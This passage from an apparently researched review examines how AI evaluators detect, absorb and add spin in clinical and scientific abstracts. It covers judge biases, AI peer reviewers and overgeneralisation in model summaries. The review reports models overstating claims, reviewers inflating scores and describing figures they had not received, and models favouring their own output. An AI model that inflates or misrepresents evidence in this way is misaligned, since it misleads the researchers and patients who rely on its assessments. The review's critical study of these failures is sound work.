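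For 10 of the 104 failed trials, o1 changed its answer from success to failure when it had the full abstract. In six of these, the abstract's conclusion did not mention the primary outcome. One conclusion stressed an improvement in a subgroup, and another mixed primary and secondary outcomes without distinguishing them. The other two were false alarms, because the conclusion correctly said that one treatment was better, but o1 had no way of knowing that this treatment was the comparator.

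As a check, one researcher read 10 randomly chosen trials that o1, given only the conclusion, had correctly classified as failures. Only one conclusion had a similar problem. But he knew which group each trial belonged to, and both groups are very small.

The method finds few spun abstracts. Audits of failed trials suggest that at least 50 of these 104 might be spun, but the method flagged 10, of which eight were plausible. It misses any conclusion that admits the trial failed and then emphasizes something else. It also misses the worst abstracts, which obscure the primary result throughout, because o1 would be wrong both times and its answers would not disagree. Based on the figures Koechli and colleagues report, o1 still mistook about three failed trials for successes after reading the full abstract.

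Koechli and colleagues suggest that editors and authors look more closely at an abstract when the tool flags it. This use suits the tool because a flag usually points to a real problem that is easy to fix, such as a conclusion that omits the primary outcome, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an abstract is free of spin.

The experiment also helps explain why models can detect spin but fail to discount it. When Koechli and colleagues gave GPT-4o a trial's title and abstract and asked whether the trial had met its primary outcome, it was right 93% of the time. Yet when Yun and colleagues asked a slightly earlier version of GPT-4o whether the treatment would benefit patients, spin raised its ratings by 3.13 points. The abstracts were different, and those in SPIIN all had spin, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the first question directs the model to one result,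 while the second lets it draw on anything in the abstract, including the authors' opinion. An evaluator might do better if it had to state the primary result before giving a rating.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the SPIIN experiment on models from 2026. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) used small, older models and tested only whether they could match planned outcomes with reported ones. The 3.38 points therefore come from models that developers have since replaced. Yun and colleagues also required the models to give a number immediately, whereas many current models reason at length before answering. Even a one-word verdict on spin reduced its effect, so longer reasoning may reduce it further, but this is an untested guess.

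The closest evidence comes from the group that ran the conclusion test. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) gave the 250 cancer abstracts to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model classified 96% or 97% of the trials correctly. The researchers then edited the abstracts so that successful trials appeared to have failed and vice versa. The models followed the edited text rather than the published result in 96% to 99% of cases.

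These models clearly use what an abstract says about its primary outcome. That would help them with a spun abstract only if the abstract reports that outcome somewhere. It also suggests that they would take a neutral version's "not more effective" at face value, as the older models probably did. But the edits changed the results and the conclusion together in every abstract, so the two always agreed, whereas in a spun abstract they often conflict. Changing only the conclusion would show which of the two a model relies on.

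Anyone who repeats the SPIIN experiment will also have to consider what the models have already seen. When Windisch and colleagues gave models only a trial's title, the models correctly judged whether the trial had succeeded 79% to 88% of the time. Some titles reveal the result, but the models may also have recognised well-known trials. Given only the article's digital identifier, a string of letters and numbers, they were right 63% to 67% of the time, slightly better than the 58% they would have scored by always answering that the trial had succeeded. SPIIN's masked drug names make recognition harder, but Yun and colleagues have since published examples of the pairs with each version labelled as spun or neutral. A newer model could have learned the answers from these, so a convincing repeat would need new abstracts.

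## How AI evaluators respond to wording when the content stays the same

The spin effect that Yun and colleagues measured combines the effects of wording and information. Tests of AI evaluators outside medicine separate the two better. Researchers change only the phrasing or presentation of an answer and check whether the model's verdict changes. Most of the texts they use are short answers rather than research papers, so the results may not carry over fully to abstracts.

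### Certainty and doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that includes 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each answer has three versions, one plain, one that expresses certainty ("I am confident that") and one that expresses doubt ("I'm not sure"). Five models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, compared each answer with a reference answer and judged whether it was correct.

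GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were worded plainly, 91.2% when they included a marker of certainty, and 73.7% when they included a marker of doubt. Markers of doubt also reduced its acceptance of wrong answers, from 17.9% to 11.4%. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers shrank from 75 percentage points to 62, so it became less accurate as well as harsher. The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of correct answers when they were worded plainly and 47.8% when they included a marker of doubt, whereas GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more correct answers with a marker of doubt than without one.

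Without a reference answer, a reader could reasonably take an author's doubt as a sign of error. These models had the reference answer, so the doubt gave no useful information. Some expressions of doubt may still have confused them, since an answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" looks like a refusal to commit.

Nine people judged 100 of the same answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% when the answers were worded plainly and 87.0% when they expressed doubt. The same change in wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy over all the answers, right and wrong, by about 10 points. With a human sample this small, a drop of about five points could have gone undetected, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's.

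Markers of certainty didn't raise acceptance for most models, and often lowered it slightly. If the same holds for abstracts, authors would gain little by expressing confidence but could gain by leaving out doubts.

Markers of doubt had a larger effect when neither answer was clearly wrong. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time, but this fell to 22.8% after the researchers added markers of doubt to GPT-4o's answers. When one answer was clearly right and the other clearly wrong, adding doubt to the right one lowered the same model's accuracy from 88.5% to 72.0%. Judgements about research more often involve choices where neither option is clearly wrong.

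*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar penalty in simulated job interviews. Seven models scored answers that had the same content but were either confident or hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". On a five-point scale, the confident answers averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, which is 20% lower. The abstract gives the penalty as 25.6%, which is roughly the gap divided by the lower score.

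An employer may reasonably prefer a candidate who sounds sure, so this penalty is easier to defend than the one in EMBER. The explanations the models gave when asked to justify their hiring decisions are more troubling. They cited a lack of detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although both versions were meant to be equally detailed. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model's explanation can wrongly attribute an effect of the wording to the content.

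Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and had a model make the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive. They then counted how many of an evaluator's correct verdicts became wrong. Leaving out verdicts that were wrong from the start separates bias from ordinary error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 5.9% of its correct verdicts, o4-mini 10.3%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 35.3%, and Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically to grade texts, 68.4%. Because both answers changed, the test cannot show whether assertive wording helped the worse answer or cautious wording hurt the better one.

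Some of these reversals are noise. Across all 12 biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 percentage points.

The effect of wording also depends on the prompt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that making one answer more assertive shifted verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points with the baseline prompt. The shift was at most 2 points with one alternative method and 8 to 14 points with another, which scored qualities such as fluency and authority. An evaluation form that asks about such qualities may therefore increase the bias.

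### Length, citations and tone

Older models tended to reward answers for being long or citing sources. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested whether this is still true by giving the same pairs of answers to two models from 2024 and five from 2026. They added one feature at a time, such as padding that repeats the answer's content, an invented citation, or an emotional tone. They also sent each original pair twice so they could subtract chance variation in each model's judgments.

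The table shows how many percentage points more or less often each model chose the better answer after that answer received the feature.

| Model | Padding | Invented citation | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +9 | +6 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | −14 | −61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −19 | −32 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −12 | −36 | −55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −11 | −39 | −60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −10 | −38 | −70 |
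| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −18 | −36 | −68 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers that contained padding or made-up citations, whereas all five newer models penalised them. The newer models penalised padding despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore length. The order of the answers, once the best-known source of bias in AI evaluators, also hardly affected their judgements. Current models may therefore show the opposite of the length and authority biases found in 2023 or 2024.

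Not all of these penalties are mistakes. Some of the citations were absurd, such as a quotation in which Nelson Mandela discusses a bird leaving its nest. A careful reader would mark an answer down for that, though perhaps not enough to prefer a worse one. The tone test has a similar problem. Both answers to each question were correct, but one was better because it was clearer. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry version included the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?", and the rewriting may have removed the clarity.

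The results are also weak evidence about spin, which is rarely as conspicuous as an angry tone or a fake reference. A model can penalise both of those and still accept "at least as effective", which is calm, conventional and short.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. As in EMBER, presentation mostly changed verdicts that were close. In all but two of the tests, added features reversed 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. The exceptions were an emotional tone and an invented citation on the better answer, which reversed even confident verdicts.

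Labels showing a text's source can have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models favoured answers attributed to an expert, followed by those attributed to an ordinary person, an AI and an unknown source. Switching the labels moved verdicts by up to 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for a Gemini model. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an audit in which AI reviewers of economics papers favoured well-known authors and elite institutions. Hiding names from an AI reviewer would remove this cue, unless the model recognises the paper.

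A false opinion can still sway an AI evaluator that checks the work itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two evaluators that inspected the same database transfer. One had first received a false expert opinion that the transfer had failed. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the one that had received the opinion still judged the transfer a failure.

### Clarity and unsupported claims

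An evaluator should sometimes reward wording. An abstract that gives the primary result in its first sentence is better than one that lists it among other results, because more readers will find it. The reward is fair if the rewording makes the evidence easier to understand, but not if it strengthens the claim without adding evidence.

Many tests of bias don't make this distinction. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that formatting swayed five models far more than the order of the answers did. It measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of text with markup such as headings and bullet points, and an order bias of at most 0.04. Part of the preference for markup may be justified, because headings can help a reader, but it is a fault if a model would choose a badly reasoned answer with headings over a sound one without them.

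A test of how evaluators respond to spin could use three versions of one abstract, all reporting the same results. The first would be hard to follow, the second clear, and the third equally clear but with an inflated conclusion. A good evaluator would rate the writing higher in the second version than in the first, but would not rate the treatment higher in the third than in the second. Separate ratings matter because clearer prose improves the report but is not evidence that the treatment works.

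### Scores and criticisms from AI reviewers

Li and colleagues compared the scores that 12 AI models gave to whole papers with those from the papers' human reviewers. Most models gave higher scores than the human reviewers, by amounts that varied between models. Llama 3.3 70B exceeded the human average by 1.5 to 2.4 points on a ten-point scale, whereas GPT-5.4 scored papers from the machine learning conference ICLR about half a point lower than people had. Most models also reported more confidence in their reviews than people did.

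In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent inflated scores by giving GPT-5-mini a reference paper for each possible score. Each reference paper had received the same score from all its human reviewers. Across 1,441 papers, the model still overrated those that human reviewers had scored low, and agreed more closely with human reviewers on stronger papers.

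Part of this pattern may be statistical. Human scores vary a lot by chance, and papers with low averages are more likely to have had harsh reviewers, so a second group of people would probably also score them higher. The same effect should make the second group score the best papers lower. GPT-5-mini roughly matched people on the best papers, which suggests that it was also lenient overall. Li and colleagues also found that AI reviewers overrate weaker papers, but the two studies share several team members and two conferences, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

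The gap is smaller when people use AI to help them review. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that AI assisted at least 15.8% of the reviews at one ICLR conference. Scores in those reviews were about 0.14 points higher than in human reviews of the same papers.

AI reviewers agree with people more closely on strengths than on weaknesses. Human reviewers in the 12-model benchmark often criticised a paper's clarity, but nearly all the models did so less. For GPT-5-mini, the share of criticisms about clarity was 20 percentage points below the human share. Several models criticised reproducibility more than people did, by up to 13 points. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that people stressed novelty and clear presentation while the model stressed rigour and technical implementation. Paying less attention to presentation could make an AI reviewer less likely to be swayed by good prose,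 but it could also make it miss misleading framing of a result.

Greater attention to rigour is useful only if the reviewer finds the errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. A model that comments on a missing figure is relying on the surrounding text or on what such figures usually show.

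In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested sensitivity to content directly by planting 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 published papers, one per copy, and checking whether AI reviews mentioned them. They also mapped how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depend on one another. AI reviewers found contradictions close to a main claim more often than those in minor details, so they focus at least partly on what matters. Real errors may be harder to spot than the planted ones, because human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not fit smoothly with the sentences around them.

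AI reviewers may also favour text that resembles their own. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that, in a simulated review process, AI reviewers scored AI-written papers significantly higher than human-written papers on the same topics, while human reviewers did not. The papers differed in substance as well as style, so wording may explain only part of the difference in scores. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that recent models preferred their own output to better human work.

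### Null results and admitted limitations

An AI reviewer that marks down null results or frank limitations would encourage authors to spin. The evidence that AI reviewers do either is indirect. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 85% of published results are positive and suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that a reviewer trained on such a literature may be poor at recognizing failure. The experiment with two versions of an invented antibiotic trial showed that orthopaedic reviewers preferred positive results. It would suit AI reviewers well if repeated with a newly invented trial.

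Li and colleagues cite a finding that models are 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat weaknesses that authors disclosed. An author who admits that a trial was small may therefore draw a criticism from an AI reviewer that an author who says nothing might avoid. Repeating a limitation need not lower the score, however, and a good reviewer would also penalise an author for hiding one. To measure how disclosure affects scores, researchers could compare the scores of the same paper with and without its limitations paragraph. If the paper scores higher without the paragraph, the reviewer is rewarding concealment, because the study's flaws are the same in both versions.

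### Ranking abstracts by the strength of their claims

Models can compare how strongly two abstracts state their claims if the prompt specifically asks them to. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) used this ability to measure rhetorical style in 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Because a bold abstract may accurately describe a strong result, they needed to separate the wording from the strength of the research.

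Researchers extracted each paper's methods and results. A model then wrote 30 new abstracts from this material, each in the style of a different character, from a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Each new abstract was within 15 words of the original's length. GPT-4o compared abstracts of the same paper two at a time and chose the one with the stronger or more sensational claims.

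To turn these choices into scores, Qiu and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each style has a strength π, and the probability that GPT-4o judges style A stronger than style B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

The score is the natural logarithm of π. If A's score is one point higher than B's, A should win about 73% of their comparisons. Developers use the same formula to train reward models, with people's preference in place of strength of claim.

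The researchers estimated the strengths of the 30 styles from 8,700 comparisons, then compared each original abstract once with each of its 30 rewritten versions. An abstract that won all 30 comparisons would otherwise have an infinite score, so they added a statistical assumption that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The scores ran from −4.74 to 4.53. When they split the styles at random into two groups of 15 and scored the papers with each group, the two rankings correlated at 0.89 on average.

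Forty-two people with computer science degrees checked a sample of 69 comparisons, and their majority choice matched GPT-4o's in 88.4% of them. Only 24 of the 69 included an original abstract. The other 45 compared two artificial styles, which may be easier to tell apart.

Asking for a rating worked much less well. When GPT-4o was also given each original abstract with its methods and results and asked to rate the overclaiming from 1 to 10, most of its ratings were 2 or 3. An evaluator that hardly separates abstracts on a scale may still rank them well in pairs. But the ranking only measures how strong a claim is relative to other descriptions of the same work. It can't show whether the evidence supports the claim, because all 31 versions of an abstract could overclaim, or none.

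Stronger abstracts did not receive better reviews. The correlation between an abstract's score and its average rating from human reviewers was −0.015. But each additional point in the abstract's score was associated with about 24 more citations, after adjusting for review ratings, subfield and year. Readers who see only the abstract may respond more to its framing than reviewers, who must read the paper. Authors may also write more boldly about work they rightly expect to matter.

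The average score fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to AI writing tools. They divided the papers from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by score and estimated how much of the text in each group a model had written. The share rose from 9.0% in the group with the weakest claims to 20.9% in the group with the strongest. The estimate was near zero for older papers, even those with bold claims, so bold writing alone doesn't raise it.

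Authors who like bold claims might also be more likely to use AI, which would produce the same pattern. But the tools themselves seem to contribute, since two thirds of the 30 artificial styles made stronger claims than the original abstracts, and the researchers found it much harder to make the model write cautiously than boldly.

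## Which types of spin AI evaluators are likely to learn from training text

An AI evaluator can overrate a treatment because it believes the spin in an abstract, or because training has given it a bias that also affects its ratings of neutral abstracts. The spin effect, which is the rating of a spun abstract minus the rating of its neutral version, measures only the first fault. Suppose a model rates the neutral version at q + c and the spun version at q + c + k, where q is the rating the evidence supports, c is a constant bias towards optimism, and k is the number of points the spin adds. Subtracting the first rating from the second leaves only k. The 3.38 points that Yun and colleagues measured could therefore come from models with no general optimism, and a model that overrated every drug by three points could have a spin effect of zero.

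To detect a bias that a model learned in training, researchers need tasks whose input contains no spin. They can ask the model to forecast a result it has not seen, or check whether its summaries add claims that are not in the source.

A model that relies on authors' conclusions has not necessarily learned spin from its training text. Training only on sound abstracts would also teach it that conclusions are a good guide to results, which would mislead it when it evaluated a spun abstract.

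### Abstracts as training targets

A model could learn spin by imitation, because it is pretrained to predict what authors write. Suppose that after a certain kind of result, 60% of authors write a spun conclusion and 40% a sound one. A model that gives the spun conclusion a probability of p has an average pretraining error of −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.6. With ideal training, the model would write spun conclusions about as often as authors do. It would also learn from reporting guidelines, critical letters and articles about spin, which may be why models can recognise spin when asked about it.

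Some developers also train models to summarise research, using the body of an article as the input and its published abstract as the correct answer. In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) collected 1.88 million such pairs from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and used four automatic measures on 10,000 of them to check how well each article supported its abstract. On AlignScore, which runs from 0 to 1, the median abstract scored 0.63 and the lowest tenth scored below 0.47. On G-Eval, which uses a language model to grade consistency, coherence and relevance, the median was 0.90. The measures often ranked the abstracts differently. The highest correlation between any two was 0.52, and SummaC scores were almost unrelated to the others.

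Some abstracts may have scored low because the researchers had removed all tables from the articles, so a correct figure that appeared only in a table could look unsupported. An abstract with spin can also score high. If it calls a drug "at least as effective" and the article's discussion section does too, the article supports the claim. An abstract can also omit the primary outcome and still contain only supported sentences.

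Paraskevopoulou and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small downloadable model, on different selections of abstracts and had it summarise 500 other articles. The table gives the summaries' mean scores, including those on FineSurE, which checks each sentence for factual errors.

| Abstracts used for training | AlignScore | FineSurE | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chosen at random | 0.825 | 0.913 | 0.843 |
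| 5,000 with the highest AlignScores | 0.883 | 0.957 | 0.849 |
| All 100,000 candidates | 0.828 | 0.935 | 0.874 |

Training on 5,000 well-supported abstracts gave better results than training on all 100,000, except on G-Eval. The gain on AlignScore is partly circular, because Paraskevopoulou and colleagues had used that measure to choose the abstracts. The gain on FineSurE is better evidence that flaws in the abstracts carry over to the model. They warn that biased interpretation may carry over too, but they did not test for spin, and they used one small model and no human judges.

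Their figures also suggest that a model does not copy every flaw in its training abstracts. The articles' original abstracts averaged 0.62 on AlignScore and 0.85 on FineSurE, while models trained on randomly chosen abstracts scored at least 0.81 and 0.90. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different articles, and automatic measures may give higher scores to summaries that stay close to the article's wording.

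*MedConclusion* (2026) is a benchmark for a narrower and riskier task, generating biomedical conclusions from structured abstracts. If developers treat the authors' conclusion as the correct answer in a task like this, a model that writes "at least as effective" after a nonsignificant result gets full credit whenever the authors wrote the same.

### A literature short of null results

Abstracts without spin could still bias a model if journals publish too few failures. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee cites Fanelli's count of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the share reporting positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Lee also cites a study of a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that about two thirds of the null results were never written up. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported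 positive results, compared with 44% of those that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome.

A distorted base rate matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose an abstract's contents are twice as likely if the treatment failed as if it worked. An evaluator that starts by giving the treatment a 50% chance of having worked should lower that to 33%, while one that starts at 85% would lower it only to 74%.

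Models may not start from such a figure, because their training text also covers failed drugs. Lee notes that more than 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved, a fact that probably appears many times in that text. Lee presents inherited optimism as an untested hypothesis and proposes testing it on 200 to 500 completed trials from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers would show models only what was known at the start of each trial, then compare the predicted chances of success with the outcomes. One difficulty is that models may have memorized the results.

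Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, reduced this problem by using results that became public after the models' training data ended. Six models forecast the effects of economic interventions from the researchers' registered plans, and nearly all the studies were randomised experiments. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions about 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra slightly exaggerated the differences between effects, since the line relating reported effects to their forecasts had a slope between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would be ideal. If one forecast was 0.20 standard deviations higher than another, the reported effects typically differed by 0.17 or 0.18.

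This result does not refute Lee's hypothesis, because Vivalt could compare forecasts only with public results. If disappointing experiments remain unpublished, a model that had learned the same bias toward successful experiments would look well calibrated. A better test would use trials whose sponsors are legally required to report their results.

In a biology benchmark by Igoe and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave hypotheses probabilities that were too low on average, which is evidence against simple optimism. However, the researchers had deliberately made half the hypotheses true. If such hypotheses are true less often in real data, a well-informed model would start with low probabilities. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration, which fits this explanation.

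### Training on preferences

Preference training could make a model overconfident even if its training text contained no spin. If people tend to choose confident summaries over careful ones, the model will be trained to produce confident summaries more often. Igoe and colleagues cite earlier findings that preference training tends to leave models overconfident.

People may not prefer overconfident claims when they notice them. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people how to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Most (64%) chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second version in 52% of its runs, often because it was direct and easier for non-experts to use. Judges who shared the participants' preferences would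 train a model to be more careful if they compared these two sentences side by side. But judges normally compare whole answers, and may pick the clearer one without noticing that it also claims more.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) appears to offer direct evidence about the effect of this training. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. They then added the two percentages and subtracted 100. They call a positive score optimistic, and 14 of the 16 models had one.

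However, a positive score shows only that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, so it cannot show optimism. A model that gives success 60% and failure 50% scores +10, and so does a model that gives success 50% and failure 60%.

Comparing models before and after post-training (the stages that follow pretraining) is more useful. Post-training lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by as much as 41 points. It can evidently change the probabilities a model gives greatly, but the direction depends on how the developer does it. Preference training may therefore add overconfidence in one model family and remove it in another.

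### Broader claims in summaries

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) provides the best evidence that models add a form of spin themselves. It covers 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from four journals covering other sciences. The 100 full articles reported clinical studies.

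A text counted as generalised if its conclusions included a generic statement, a result in the present tense or a recommendation for action. A generic statement describes a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most", as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of them, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

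Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. The table shows how many of the 100 medical summaries had one. Of the original abstracts, 20 did.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
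| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by three of the models with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as the models generalising nearly five times as often, which mistakes a ratio of odds for a ratio of frequencies. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, this odds ratio would imply about 68% for the models, a little over twice as many.

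Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they did not test this. Prompting models to work "step by step" made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds by 76%.

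Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that Claude models did not share the tendency to overgeneralise, because none differed significantly from the original abstracts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they take a nonsignificant difference as evidence of no difference. In their regression, its odds ratio was 2.28 (95% confidence interval about 0.95 to 5.45), close to the 2.42 for ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralise. The two models produced 40 and 41 generalised summaries. The evidence that Claude models are an exception is stronger for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

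Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the definition of a generalised conclusion also matters. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as overgeneralisation even if the evidence justifies the broader claim. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the source and did not judge whether each claim was true. That is a reasonable standard for a summary, but it does not measure how often the models misled anyone.

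They offer two explanations that correspond to the routes above. Models may have learned to generalise too far from scientists, who often do so, or from people who reward confident and widely applicable answers. They support the second explanation by noting that ChatGPT-4.5, then only a research preview, generalised less than most of the finished models. This is weak support because it comes from one model that differs from the rest in many other ways.

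### Tests of newer models

Peters and colleagues also tested how ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 interpret other people's conclusions. They showed 18 one-sentence conclusions, each in generic, past-tense and hedged forms, to 432 people and ran each model 50 times. When rating how broadly the generic conclusions applied on a five-point scale, biomedical researchers scored them 0.48 points lower than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 scored them 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. The gap between ChatGPT-5 and researchers was wider for credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated 1.05 points higher than laypeople did and researchers rated 0.24 points lower.

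These results suggest that models rate bare scientific claims more highly than experts do. Some of the higher ratings may be justified, since the conclusions came from leading journals and several, such as the benefit of statins, are well established. A model that recognises a true claim should rate it highly. Testing models on invented findings would remove the advantage of recognition.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested current models on a harder task, writing long reports from many web sources. For each main claim in a report, one AI system searched the cited documents for support and another searched for limits and contradictions. A model then scored the claim from 1 (well matched to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On the largest set of questions, the share of claims scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol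 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Typical faults included extending a result beyond the study's conditions and using phrases such as "definitively proves".

The percentages are approximate. One human annotator agreed with 62% of the judgements that a claim deserved a score of 3 or more, and two annotators gave the same score to only 58% of claims. Many of the questions were about AI research, not medicine. But the models from 2025 clearly still overgeneralised, and Claude models no longer stood out as the most careful.

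One cause was that the models relied mostly on search extracts instead of reading their sources. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write the reports again, this time giving them the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

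| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The models still overstated many claims when given the full documents but no special instructions, so missing information explains only part of the problem. Much of the rest seems to be a default writing style that detailed instructions can change. This is consistent with a habit learned in training, but it doesn't show whether the models learned it from the training text or from training on people's preferences.

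### Verdicts by type

The table below gives a verdict on each main type of spin. The frequencies come from different kinds of study, so they are not comparable.

| Type | How common it is | Visible in the abstract? | Learned in training? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | Broad conclusions in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, not all unjustified | Usually | Yes | Moderate |
| Linguistic spin | 20 of 71 myeloma trial reports | Yes | Yes in writing, unclear in rating | Low to moderate |
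| Equivalence claimed from a nonsignificant result | Most common form in seven investigations | Yes, if the design and interval are given | Probably | Low |
| Causal wording | 68 of 128 non-randomised studies | Yes, if the design is given | Probably | Low |
| Unsupported recommendations | 24% of 423 medical AI studies | Yes | Little sign of it | Moderate for older models |
| Stress on secondary or subgroup results | Most common form in allergy trials | Only if the primary outcome is named | Little sign of it | Low |
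| Omitted harms | 144 of 160 robotic physiotherapy abstracts | Only as a gap | Mostly missing information | Moderate |
| Outcome switching | Only registrations can reveal it | No | Missing information | High |

**Overgeneralisation.** Several groups of models added this type of spin to texts that did not contain it, so they cannot only have been taking the texts at face value. Some may have been applying to medicine a style that is normal in the other sciences. Among the original abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 88 of the 100 from other sciences had a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical ones. When the four older models summarised these abstracts after a simple request, the figure for the other sciences stayed between 83 and 91, while three of the four raised the medical figure to between 34 and 51. This evidence is limited because the figure for the other sciences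 had little room to rise. But imitating medical abstracts alone would not produce the 89 generalised summaries from Llama 3.3.

An evaluator with this habit might not object when an abstract makes a claim about everyone based on a trial in one group of patients. The ratings by ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek suggest the same, but none of these experiments tested whether models that write broader summaries also rate overgeneralised abstracts higher.

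**Linguistic spin.** Models often write in a stronger style than researchers do. Two thirds of the artificial styles that Qiu and colleagues generated made stronger claims than the original abstracts, and phrases like "definitively proves" appear in reports by recent models. But many of the broad summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee collected included hedges such as "suggests" and "may", so models do not always remove hedges when they broaden a claim.

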